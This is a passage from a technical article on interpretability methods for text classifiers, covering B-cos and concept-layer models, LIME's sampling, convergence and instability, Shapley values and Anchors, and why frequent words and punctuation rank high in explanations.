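Unlike a linear classifier's constant, b(x) changes with the text, because G(x) does. Suppose one unit computes 2x − 1 and then applies ReLU. For x = 1, the input contributes 2 and the bias term contributes −1, so the output is 1. For x = 0.4, the sum is negative, so the output is 0 and the bias term contributes nothing. Some of the network's response to the words would therefore be included in b(x), with no obvious way to divide it among the tokens.

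Wang and colleagues therefore remove every bias term, including those in the attention layers. They also remove the tanh function from the final classification step, because writing it as a multiplication requires the factor tanh(x)/x, which causes numerical problems near 0. The score is then

score = w₁(x) · x₁ + w₂(x) · x₂ + … + wₙ(x) · xₙ

where xₜ is the input vector of token t and wₜ(x) is the part of W(x) that applies to it. Nothing is left over, as in a linear classifier, but unlike a raw weight, wₜ(x) depends on all the other words in the text. Deleting "rude" would change the contributions of "clean" and "staff" as well, so the score need not change by exactly the contribution of "rude".

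A complete list can still be hard to read if dozens of irrelevant tokens have small contributions. The exponent B is meant to reduce them. An ordinary layer computes the product of the lengths of a weight vector and an input vector and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos layer sets the length of the weight vector to 1 and raises the size of the cosine to the power B, keeping its sign. For an input vector of length 1, the outputs are:

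| B | Close match (cosine 0.9) | Poor match (cosine 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 0.854 | 0.032 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 0.768 | 0.003 | 243 |

With a larger B, a weight vector produces a strong output only for inputs it closely matches. Training therefore pushes the weight vectors towards patterns that matter for the task, and fewer tokens receive contributions far from zero.

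To build a B-cos classifier, Wang and colleagues modify a pre-trained network and then train it on labelled texts, with B = 1.5 in the main experiments. They report that accuracy was at most about 1 point lower than for an ordinary BERT classifier on AG News and on HateXplain, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic posts. The loss on HateXplain appears somewhat larger in their separate comparison of design choices, where the B-cos model scored 78.64% and the ordinary one 80.77%. On IMDB, accuracy fell 4.21 points, from 94.06% to 89.85%, but twenty additional rounds of pre-training on unlabelled text raised it to 91.75%.

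The contributions are also quick to compute. In a timing test on 100 IMDB reviews, they took 0.08 seconds, compared with 6.82 seconds for LIME on the ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues report that the contributions did better than post-hoc methods in deletion tests and readers' ratings.

Raising B too far made the classifier worse. About 60% of HateXplain posts are toxic, and at B = 2.5 the model labelled too many posts as toxic. It also gave larger contributions to the two markers that BERT adds at the start and end of every text. Since these markers carry no information about the content, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the proportion of toxic labels. The model may have been using the markers in place of the missing constant.

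The same model relied more on words that only happen to accompany toxic posts. Of the test posts containing "black", 49.02% were toxic. The ordinary classifier labelled 52.94% of them as toxic, and the B-cos models labelled 59.80% at B = 1, 56.86% at B = 1.5 and 73.53% at B = 2.5. A faithful explanation can help a developer notice this reliance, but the change that shortened the explanations also worsened the bias.

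### Concepts instead of words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), which Guide Labs released in August, applies the idea of an exact sum to models that generate text. It is relevant to classifiers because a language model chooses each token by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary.

It argues that nothing in ordinary training makes a model contain quantities that people can use as explanations. Training rewards correct predictions, but it doesn't require the hidden states to separate into meaningful parts or the model to respond sensibly to a missing word. Post-hoc methods have to assume these properties. A small classifier trained on the hidden states may find information that the model never uses. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, when people usually want to know what would happen without a word, and deleting the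 word may produce a text unlike any in the training data. Equally accurate models can also have contradictory explanations.

Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but object that nothing guarantees they will. This objection doesn't apply to bag-of-words logistic regression, whose form ensures that each word's contribution is exact. It is strongest for networks whose internal vectors have no meaning until somebody assigns one.

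Their solution is to insert a layer of concepts just before the output. Using a library of more than 33,000 concepts, they labelled the training texts and trained the model to recognize them. The layer splits the final hidden state into three parts: a sum over these named concepts, a sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a residual. If a named concept has an activation of a, between 0 and 1, and a learned vector c, it contributes

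a × (c · u)

to the score of an output token with output weights u. After training, c · u is fixed. The formula is therefore a linear classifier's value times raw weight, with concepts in place of words, and adding the unnamed concepts and the residual gives the score exactly.

An exact sum is only readable if its parts have names. In Steerling-8B, the team's model with 8 billion parameters, concepts accounted for 0.876 of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Leaving out the residual would raise the figure to 1 without making the sum easier to read. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because the model performed considerably worse without it.

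The names seem reasonable. Eight people rated how well labels fitted the words associated with 34 of the concepts. The automatically generated labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by other people averaged 3.50. This is evidence that the library is readable, but it doesn't establish that the model uses each concept as its label suggests.

To test whether the design limits larger models, the team trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer had a small effect on how performance improved with scale, and the performance loss did not grow. All four interpretability measures also improved. Training directly encourages three of them, such as the accuracy with which the model detects named concepts, so those gains are less surprising. The fourth, which training doesn't directly encourage, measures how well the output tokens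 favoured by a concept's vector fit its label. A language model rated this fit at 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

During the first long training run, scores on two benchmarks also declined in the second half, and the named and unnamed concepts began to encode overlapping information. When the team tried to steer a late version of the model by adding a concept's vector to its hidden states, the activations of roughly a third of the concepts stayed near zero, however strongly they steered. The final sum was still exact for those concepts, but changing the earlier layers did not have the effect a user would expect from the label. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of steering during training, and they added a steering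 phase to a later run.

The concept layer can show that "sports" adds 2.0 to a score, but not which input words activated "sports", because an ordinary transformer computes the activations. To find those words, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while gradually replacing a blank placeholder with the actual token. Steerling-8B learned to fill in such placeholders during training, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a missing word. The resulting list of words is a post-hoc explanation because it is calculated separately from the prediction, although the team regards it as part of the model's inherent interpretability.

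## What LIME's random deletions recover

LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, not the internal quantities described so far. Because the procedure is the same for every classifier, researchers can run it on simple ones whose workings they know and check what it recovers.

### How LIME builds its list

LIME starts from the distinct words in the text. The hotel review "The room was clean, but the staff was rude." has seven, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. To make one altered version, LIME draws a number from one to seven, each equally likely, chooses that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. If it draws three and chooses "was", "clean" and "staff", both copies of "was" disappear and the result is "The room, but the rude."

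Because LIME first draws the number of words to delete, versions that lose one word are as common as versions that lose half. If it tossed a coin for every word, nearly all versions of a long text would lose about half their words.

LIME then gets the classifier's probability for each version, even if the deletions have made the text incoherent. With the invented weights for the hotel review, the version above has a score of −2.2 and a 0.10 probability of being positive, compared with 0.20 for the full review.

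Versions closer to the original count for more. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the formula for a version that has lost s of the text's d distinct words:

distance = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

weight = e^(−distance² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls as LIME deletes more words. LIME's code multiplies the distance by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around that code, lists the other main defaults as 5,000 versions and 10 words in the final list. For the hotel review, the default weights are:

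| Distinct words deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Next, LIME fits the surrogate model:

probability ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

Here z is 1 if the version keeps the word and 0 if LIME deleted it. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 versions and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty makes almost no difference.

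The last step shortens the list of words. In the original method, Ribeiro and colleagues used the lasso to select a fixed number of words, then refitted the coefficients with only those words. Refitting can change the coefficients because the selected words take over some of the effect of the ones left out. This happens because a version of the text that keeps one word has probably lost few words overall, so it tends to keep others too. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

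### What the coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that as the number of versions grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. If all versions count equally and the text has many distinct words, the coefficient of a word is approximately

3 × (average output when LIME keeps the word − the mean of such averages over all words)

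Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever a message contains "refund" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 in versions that keep "refund". In versions that keep some other word, "refund" is also kept two-thirds of the time, so the average is 2/3. The coefficient of "refund" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1. Every other word correctly gets about 0, since it doesn't affect the output.

The explanations are also linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, apart from sampling noise. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its coefficients are the averages of the trees' coefficients, again apart from sampling noise.

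If a linear classifier's features are plain word counts and LIME explains its score, the surrogate has the same form as the classifier. Deleting every "was" from the hotel review removes exactly that word's contribution of −0.6, so LIME would recover −0.6 for "was" and −2.1 for "rude". LIME normally explains the probability instead, so its usual figures for the review are smaller.

With normalized TF-IDF, the match is only proportional. Normalizing means dividing every TF-IDF value by the length of the whole vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Deleting words shortens the vector, so the values of the remaining words rise. In versions that keep a particular word, its value averages about 1.225 times its value in the full text. In versions that keep some other word, the average is only about 0.770 times, because the particular word is missing from a third of them.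 For a linear model, the coefficient is therefore

3 × (1.225 − 0.770) × raw weight × value ≈ 1.36 × raw weight × value

A word with a raw weight of 2.0 and a TF-IDF value of 0.30 contributes 0.60 to the score, but LIME gives it a coefficient of about 0.82. If LIME scales every word's contribution by the same factor, it still ranks the words correctly, but the coefficients no longer add up to the score.

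The formula assumes that the model's output is linear, which is true of a logistic regression's score but not of its probability. Mardaoui and Garreau also assume an infinitely wide bandwidth and many distinct words, and they ignore the penalty and the step that shortens the list. The formula also requires that no single word dominate the TF-IDF vector. A word with a value of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the vector's squared length, so deleting the other words can't raise its value by much. For such a word, their more detailed approximation gives a factor of about 1.10 instead of 1.36, so LIME understates a dominant word relative to minor ones.

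In their simulations, the formula predicted LIME's coefficients well even at the default bandwidth. They gave a linear model random raw weights and ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. A review with 52 distinct words gave similar results. At a bandwidth of ν = 0.05, the formula overestimated the size of the coefficients.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these simulations suggest. For a model whose output is at most 1, the number of versions that guarantees an error below ε is proportional to

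d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) / ε²

apart from a logarithmic term. At ν = 0.25, the exponential alone is e^160, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Nobody could run that many versions, so the theorem doesn't show that 5,000 are enough. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the true requirement grows more slowly with the number of distinct words, since longer reviews caused no visible trouble. For now, the evidence that the default is adequate comes from simulations on short reviews.

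They also could not prove that a word the model ignores gets a coefficient of exactly zero. This may be unavoidable with normalized TF-IDF, because deleting an ignored word still changes the values of the other words.

### Interactions and bandwidth

A linear surrogate has no way to represent a word whose effect depends on another word. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 only when "good" is present and "not" is absent. Fitting a linear model to the four combinations, with equal weights, gives

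output ≈ 0.25 + 0.5 × good − 0.5 × not

| "good" | "not" | Classifier | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.25 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.75 |
| absent | present | 0 | −0.25 |
| present | present | 0 | 0.25 |

For a text that contains both words, the fit gives 0.25, but the classifier outputs 0. The fit is also off by 0.25 on the other three combinations. More samples won't reduce these errors, because the fit already uses every combination.

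The list "good" +0.5, "not" −0.5 suggests that the two words work separately, but "not" has no effect unless "good" is present, and deleting "good" from "not good" leaves the output at 0. A classifier that computed the linear fit itself would get exactly the same list. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling the user how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on the altered versions. Here the fit accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the output, so a user given that figure would know the list is incomplete.

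Mardaoui and Garreau's theory gives the same +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not" for a long text when all versions count equally. With a very narrow bandwidth, only versions that have lost a word or two count. LIME then measures the effect of small changes to the full text, so the coefficient of "not" approaches −1 and that of "good" approaches 0. Both results describe the classifier accurately, the first as an average over texts that may have lost most of their words and the second near the original text.

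This helps explain why the bandwidth can change the sign of a coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at ν = 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. This could happen if the word lowered the output in a nearly complete review but raised it when much of the review was gone. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they don't consider the default satisfactory. Someone who sees only the default list would not know that a different bandwidth could make "came" appear as evidence for the other side.

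LIME is better at finding the words a classifier uses than at showing how the classifier combines them. Mardaoui and Garreau also tested a decision tree that outputs 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" are both present. For a long text containing all three, with equal weights, their theory gives "food" about 0.7, the other two about 0.2 each and the remaining words almost nothing. These are the right three words in a reasonable order, but the list doesn't show that "food" is enough by itself or that "about" and "everything" only work as a pair.

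### Differences between runs

LIME's random draws add some error to every coefficient. The hotel review has only 127 possible altered versions, so 5,000 draws should produce each one at least about 20 times. A text with 30 distinct words has over a billion possible versions, so different runs use different samples.

For the "not good" classifier and a long text, the usual formula for regression error gives a random error in each coefficient of roughly 0.01 with 5,000 equally weighted versions and roughly 0.1 with 50. An error of 0.01 hardly affects a coefficient of 0.5, but it can reorder words whose coefficients differ by less than 0.01, and long texts contain many such words. The ranking can therefore change from run to run even when the top word stays the same.

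In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, an early study of this for text, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured how much LIME's lists for three BERT-type classifiers changed with the number of versions sampled. Using the same unaltered texts, they compared lists made from 1,000 to 7,000 versions with the list from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82.0% for tweets, 84.0% for descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% for the longer IMDB film reviews. These figures mix random variation with the effect of changing the sample size, so two runs at 5,000 might agree more closely. The lists became steadier as the number of versions grew. Burger and colleagues also criticized an earlier study for using only 500 versions, which made LIME look less stable than it is at its default setting.

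Much longer documents need far more samples. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used LIME on a neural classifier of cancer pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long. With 5,000 versions of a report, the explanation changed between runs. After repeating LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged that about 50,000 versions were close to the minimum for repeatable results, though they give no numerical measure of repeatability. The larger sample increased the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. They switched to multiplying each word's input vector by its gradient, which took 50 minutes for 1,000 reports, versus roughly 80 hours for LIME.

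Small edits to the text can also change the list. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) altered 180 inputs to a BERT sentiment classifier and compared LIME with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. The top word changed in 74.4% of cases for LIME and 58.9% for leave-one-out. Some of this instability must come from the classifier, because leave-one-out involves no random sampling. Leave-one-out explanations of larger models such as Llama 70B were much steadier than those of BERT.

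Any such percentage depends heavily on how researchers compare two lists. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed "vomit" to "puked" and "lot" to "lots" in a patient's description of symptoms. LIME put "heartburn" first both times, while "choking" moved from fourth to second and "eat" from second to fourth. The similarity of the two lists ranged from 0.10, on a measure that counts differences in rank, to 0.90, on one that considers which words appear and gives more weight to those with large coefficients. A person who wants to know the main reason for a prediction would find the lists almost identical.

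### Proposed repairs

Instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025), and researchers have proposed many remedies. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, distinguishes instability from explanations that aren't specific enough to the text and surrogates that fit the classifier poorly. Solving one of these problems may leave the others unsolved. For example, fixing the random seed, which DIANNA allows, produces the same explanation every time but doesn't make it more accurate.

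Some fixes change how LIME chooses the altered versions. *Green LIME* uses statistical design of experiments to select informative versions, so it needs fewer of them. The older S-LIME keeps sampling until a statistical test indicates that the explanation is stable, which can take much longer.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced the instability of LIME for images to its weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had expected to protect it from sampling noise. LIME uses a different distance for images than for text, and when a picture is divided into 20 regions, a version missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the penalty outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. This diagnosis doesn't apply to text at the default bandwidth, because a version missing half its words still has a weight of about 0.50.

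GLIME draws versions close to the original more often and weights them all equally. In theory, this gives the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer versions. For images at LIME's default bandwidth, Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 versions, while lists from different LIME runs overlapped by only about 0.4 out of 1 even with more than 2,000. But at that bandwidth, one form of GLIME keeps each region with a probability of about 0.9999999. A sample of 400 versions would almost certainly contain only copies of the original image, so agreement between runs would be little evidence of which regions matter. GLIME also needed fewer versions at wider bandwidths, which is better evidence for the method.

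*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace words instead of deleting them, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The language model tries to preserve the classifier's label in half of the versions and to reverse it in the other half. The method needs only 20 versions per text, but its coefficients measure the effect of replacing a word rather than deleting it. If the language model replaces "good" with "awful", the coefficient reflects the difference between those two words.

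Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts by checking whether it ranked words that people had marked as important above other words. On a film review dataset, it scored 0.681, where 0.5 is chance, and they report that this was 34% higher than LIME's score. This tests plausibility. The comparison may have put LIME at a disadvantage, because they give its default bandwidth as 0.75, not 25. If they used 0.75 in LIME's text code, a 20-word sentence with one word missing would have a weight of about 0.003, and one with two words missing would have a weight below one ten-billionth.

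Another option is to drop the surrogate. FRED, which Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, introduced, removes each token with a probability of one half. A word's importance is then

average output over all versions − average output over versions without the word

FRED uses about 3,000 versions by default, which gives any particular set of up to ten tokens a 95% chance of all being absent from at least one version. An average based on a single version is unreliable, but each individual token is missing from about 1,500 versions, so its importance is much more reliable. On the "not good" classifier, this formula gives "good" +0.25 and "not" −0.25. These values are half of LIME's and, like LIME's, don't show the interaction.

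### Shapley values and Anchors

Shapley values, which come from game theory, also assign each word a number. The words are added one at a time to an empty text, and a word's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order. For "not good", adding "good" first raises the output by 1, and adding "not" then lowers it by 1. In the reverse order, neither word changes the output. The averages are +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", the same as LIME's coefficients.

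Shapley values always add up to the change in output from the empty text to the full one, which is 0 here, so they account for the output exactly. LIME's two coefficients also sum to 0, but its constant of 0.25 makes the surrogate wrong for the full text. Shapley values still don't show that "not" matters only because of "good".

Computing the values directly means running the classifier on every combination of words, so Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample. It fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but without a penalty and with different weights. As Tan and colleagues show, a version that keeps k of d words has the weight

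(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. For seven distinct words, the weight is 0.143 for versions that keep either one word or six, and 0.014 for those that keep three or four. LIME gives very little weight to a version with a single word left, whereas Kernel SHAP gives it as much as a version that has lost only one. The formula is infinite for the empty and full texts, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly.

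Sampling makes Kernel SHAP vary between runs too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran it five times on each prediction of a neural network for tabular data. With random sampling, the feature that was most important on average came first in about 96% to 97% of runs on two datasets, but in only 70.2% on a third dataset, which covered consumer credit. Those models had no text inputs, so the figures don't measure how often the top word in a review's explanation would change.

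Anchors, a 2018 follow-up to LIME by the same team, returns a single rule, whereas LIME returns a number for each word. The rule is a set of words, called an anchor, that is enough to preserve the prediction. If the method keeps those words and randomly replaces the others with a placeholder, the classifier must give the same label at least 95% of the time by default. Among the sets that qualify, Anchors looks for the shortest. For the text "not good", the anchor is "not", because the output is 0 whenever "not" is present. This describes the prediction more directly than LIME's two coefficients do, but it doesn't show that "good" would matter if "not" were removed.

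*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compared Anchors with LIME on simple classifiers. One classifier labelled a review positive if it contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", while LIME also gave positive coefficients to "not" and "bad".

Because of the 95% threshold, an anchor can omit a word that the classifier requires. Another of their classifiers required both "very" and "good". When the review contained four copies of "very", the anchor included both words, but with five copies it included only "good". Anchors replaces each copy independently with a probability of one half, so all four disappear in 6.25% of versions and all five in only 3.1%. With five copies, "good" alone therefore exceeds the 95% threshold. LIME treats the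 two reviews alike because it deletes all copies of a word together.

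## Why common words and punctuation rank high

Lists of influential words often rank "the", "and" or a full stop above words clearly related to the label. This happens with the exact contributions of a linear classifier as well as with LIME, so errors in the explanation method can't be the only reason. A common word can rank high because its count is high, because it acts like a constant, because it corrects for the length of the text, or because its use differs between classes, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

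### Small weights and high counts

Suppose a linear classifier uses plain counts to score how positive a restaurant review is. Four tokens in one review have these invented values:

| Token | Raw weight | Count | Average count | Contribution | Centred contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | +0.6 | 6 | 5.5 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| full stop | −0.3 | 8 | 7.0 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| great | +2.0 | 1 | 0.2 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
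| slow | −1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.35 |

"Great" has more than three times the raw weight of "the", but "the" contributes more because it occurs six times. The full stop has the smallest raw weight but the second-largest contribution.

These contributions are correct because deleting every "the" would lower the score by 3.6. But an average review contains "the" 5.5 times and gets 3.3 from it, so only the remaining 0.3 distinguishes this review from others. The centred contribution measures that difference, and it ranks "great" and "slow" at the top and the two common tokens at the bottom.

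LIME has the same problem. For this classifier's score, it would give "the" a coefficient of about 3.6, because it deletes all six copies together. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that with TF-IDF values, LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the contributions, so a frequent word ranks higher in both LIME's list and the intrinsic one.

A software setting can change this ranking. DIANNA's wrapper treats each position in the text separately, so it would list "the" six times at about 0.6 each, below "great" and "slow", though the total for "the" would still be 3.6.

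### Common words as a second constant

A token that occurs equally often in every text adds the same amount to every score, which is exactly what the constant does. Suppose "the" occurs five times in every training text and the classifier needs to add 2.6 to every score, perhaps because most of the reviews are positive. Any combination that satisfies

constant + 5 × weight = 2.6

gives the same predictions. If training penalizes large weights but not the constant, the cheapest solution is a weight of 0 and a constant of 2.6. Some training programs penalize the constant too. With a squared penalty on both, the cheapest solution is a constant of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5. The table would then show a contribution of +2.5 for "the", although the number reflects the share of positive reviews and has nothing to do with the word.

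Real counts vary a little, so the match is never perfect, but it is close for "the" and the full stop in texts of similar length. The large contributions of the start and end markers in the B-cos classifier may have a similar cause.

### Words that correct other counts

Long texts contain more of nearly every word, so a count can be high only because the text is long. Suppose messages to a company contain "problem" once for every ten uses of "the", and complaints contain it two more times than that. The best score is then

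score = count of "problem" − 0.1 × count of "the"

A message with three uses of "problem" scores 0 if it also has 30 uses of "the" and 2 if it has only 10, so the classifier labels only the second a complaint. If complaints are as long as other messages on average, the count of "the" doesn't help predict the label by itself, but the classifier needs it to adjust the count of "problem" for message length. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

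*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem for recordings of brain activity. In its simplest example, one channel contains the signal of interest plus interference, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel contains only that interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The weights are +1 and −1, so they are equally large even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

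In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the other 0.04, and the best combination of the two 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the criticism to post-hoc methods, citing proofs that LIME, Shapley values and several gradient methods also give importance to suppressors. They add that simple, supposedly interpretable models have the same weakness, because nobody can interpret a weight without knowing how the features are related in the training data. The weight of −0.1 for "the" would mean something different if the counts of "the" and "problem" were independent.

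This is a strong objection to using explanations to learn about language, but a weaker one to the claim that they are faithful. In the message with 30 uses of "the", the word lowers the score by 3, and without it the classifier would label the message a complaint. A list that shows "the" at −3 is therefore faithful, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that people who write "the" more often complain less.

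To check whether "the" ranks high because it tracks text length, developers can add length as a separate feature and retrain the model. If the weight of "the" then shrinks towards zero, the model was probably using the word as a proxy for length.

### Common words that carry information

Some common words are more frequent in one class than another. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) cites a 2001 study suggesting that suicidal poets used "I", "me" and "mine" more than other poets did, and "we" and "ours" less. A 2004 study found that depressed students also used more first-person singular pronouns in their essays. Pronouns and other function words can also help classifiers identify an author or detect deception, because people choose them largely by habit, whatever the topic.

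Other function words matter because they are relevant to the task. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) used a dataset of medical abstracts in which the classifier predicts whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. The explanations gave high importance to "not" and, after a change to the training, to "than". Both are reasonable when the text includes phrases such as "significantly higher than". Filtering them out as noise would hide some of the best evidence.

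Centred contributions help separate this cause from high counts alone. If "I" has a raw weight of 0.3 and an average count of 4, and appears 12 times in one post, its contribution is +3.6 and its centred contribution is +2.4. The six uses of "the" in the restaurant review also contribute +3.6, but only +0.3 remains after centring.

### Tokens that can never appear

Some common tokens are missing from explanations because the software discards them. By default, scikit-learn's text vectorizers convert text to lower case and keep only runs of at least two letters, digits or underscores, so the classifier never receives punctuation, "a" or "I". "Don't" becomes "don" because the apostrophe splits the word and "t" is too short. A developer who trained a depression classifier with these settings would lose "I", the pronoun that the earlier studies found informative. The full stop in the restaurant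 table could appear only if the developer had changed the settings.

LIME splits the text again, using its own rule. By default, DIANNA has LIME split at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore. This keeps single-letter words, so LIME can list "I" even when the classifier ignores it, though the word's coefficient should then be close to zero.

The opposite mismatch, in which the classifier uses tokens that the explanation leaves out, is worse. BERT-type classifiers process punctuation as tokens, but with its default settings, LIME neither deletes nor lists it. The marks stay in every altered version of the text, so any fixed effect they have becomes part of the surrogate model's constant term. If three exclamation marks led the classifier to label a review as negative, LIME would not list them, even with more samples.

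Interpreto, another library that implements LIME, lets users explain a prediction by tokens, words or sentences, and defaults to words. Larger units produce a shorter list, but the explanation then either includes the effect of punctuation in that of a larger unit or omits it.

### The discharge summaries

Miok and colleagues trained a neural classifier to predict, from the discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. They took LIME's ten highest-ranked tokens for each of 20 summaries and charted the 20 tokens that occurred most often. These included underscores, numbers and function words. After they removed stop words and non-alphabetic tokens, the most frequent ones included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

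Miok and colleagues conclude that uninformative tokens often rank high simply because of their frequency or position in the document. The tally doesn't establish this, because it favours common words even if every individual list is accurate. A word that occurs in all 20 summaries and makes the top ten in six of them ranks above a medical term that makes the top ten in all four summaries where it occurs. Dividing each word's count by the number of summaries that contain it would remove this bias.

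Some of the tokens may also be informative. The summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database that replaces names, dates and other identifying details with underscores. Patients who stay longer may see more doctors and have more dates on record, so underscores could be evidence of a long stay. "No" can negate a symptom. Numbers may be parts of a useful value, since LIME's default rule splits a dose of "0.5" into "0" and "5".

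The rule treats underscores as part of a word, which also explains how they can appear in a list that has no full stops. Miok and colleagues print an altered note that is consistent with this rule, with commas and a colon remaining where words have disappeared.

### Remedies that change the model

A stop-word list removes selected words before training. The contributions still add up exactly to the score, but the score comes from a different classifier. Developers therefore need to compare accuracy with and without the list, especially when pronouns or negation might matter. scikit-learn's built-in English list contains "no", "not", "bill", "fire" and "system", so a bank that used it to sort complaints would lose the word "bill". Without common words, the classifier also can't correct for text length unless the developer adds length as a feature or normalizes the counts.

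TF-IDF reduces the influence of common words without removing them. Mardaoui and Garreau write that it prevents words such as "the" from getting high weight, but their own formula offers only limited protection. It multiplies a token's count by

ln((N + 1) / (Nⱼ + 1)) + 1

where N is the number of documents and Nⱼ is the number that contain the token. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that occurs in all of them has a factor of 1, and a word that occurs in 100 has a factor of about 5.6. Six uses of "the" therefore give a value of 6.0, compared with 5.6 for one use of the rare word. Normalizing divides both values by the same number, so "the" still comes out ahead if the raw weights are equal.

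The added 1 in the formula keeps the factor for "the" from falling to zero. Without it, TF-IDF would remove any word that occurs in every document, even an informative pronoun. A milder option than dropping the 1 is to replace the count with 1 + ln(count), which reduces a count of six to 2.8. The classifier could then distinguish six uses from five less clearly than two from one.

TF-IDF also affects training. Before normalization, "the" needs a raw weight of 1 to add 1 to the score for each occurrence, while the rare word needs only about 0.18. A penalty on squared weights is therefore about 31 times as large for "the", which encourages the classifier to rely on rare words. Without a penalty, training could choose weights that cancel out the IDF factors.

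Burdisso and colleagues' classifier, SS3, builds the discount into each word's value:

value = local value × significance × sanction

The local value compares a word's frequency in a category with that of the category's most frequent word, so it is close to 1 for stop words. Significance is near 0 if the word is about equally common in every category. The sanction reduces the value of a word that is significant in several categories. In an example with food, technology and business as the categories, "the" has a local value of 0.92 and a significance of 0.05, so its final value is below 0.05. "Bread" falls only from 0.65 to 0.61 for food. "Apple" falls from 0.70 to 0.35 for technology because it is also significant elsewhere.

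Because SS3 classifies texts with these discounted values, they form an intrinsic explanation, and nothing has to be hidden afterwards. However, the published formula has a flaw when there are only two categories. It divides the distance between a word's local value and the median by the median of those distances, and with two categories these are always equal. A word with local values of 0.92 and 0.91 thus gets the same significance in its higher category as a word with 0.92 and 0.10, so the discount can't distinguish "the" from an informative word. This affects depression detection, the task on which Burdisso and colleagues tested SS3, because it has two categories. SS3 still outperformed the entries in a 2017 competition on that task, so a classifier can be accurate even if this part of its explanation is poor.

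In 2021, Chrysostomou and Aletras tried to steer BERT-type classifiers away from uninformative words. They scored words with TextRank, a keyword method based on links between nearby words, and penalized the classifier during training if its last-layer attention weights differed from those scores. The F1 score stayed the same on three datasets and fell by 0.01 or 0.02 on the other two. On film reviews, punctuation and conjunctions such as "and" became less important. Removing the top-ranked words also changed predictions sooner in 19 of 20 comparisons, which suggests that the explanations became more faithful.

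TextRank's drawback is that it doesn't use the labels, so it can draw attention to a keyword that is irrelevant to the task, or away from a function word that matters. On news stories, the modified classifier gave high importance to unidentified symbols, a limitation Chrysostomou and Aletras acknowledge.

### Remedies that change only the explanation

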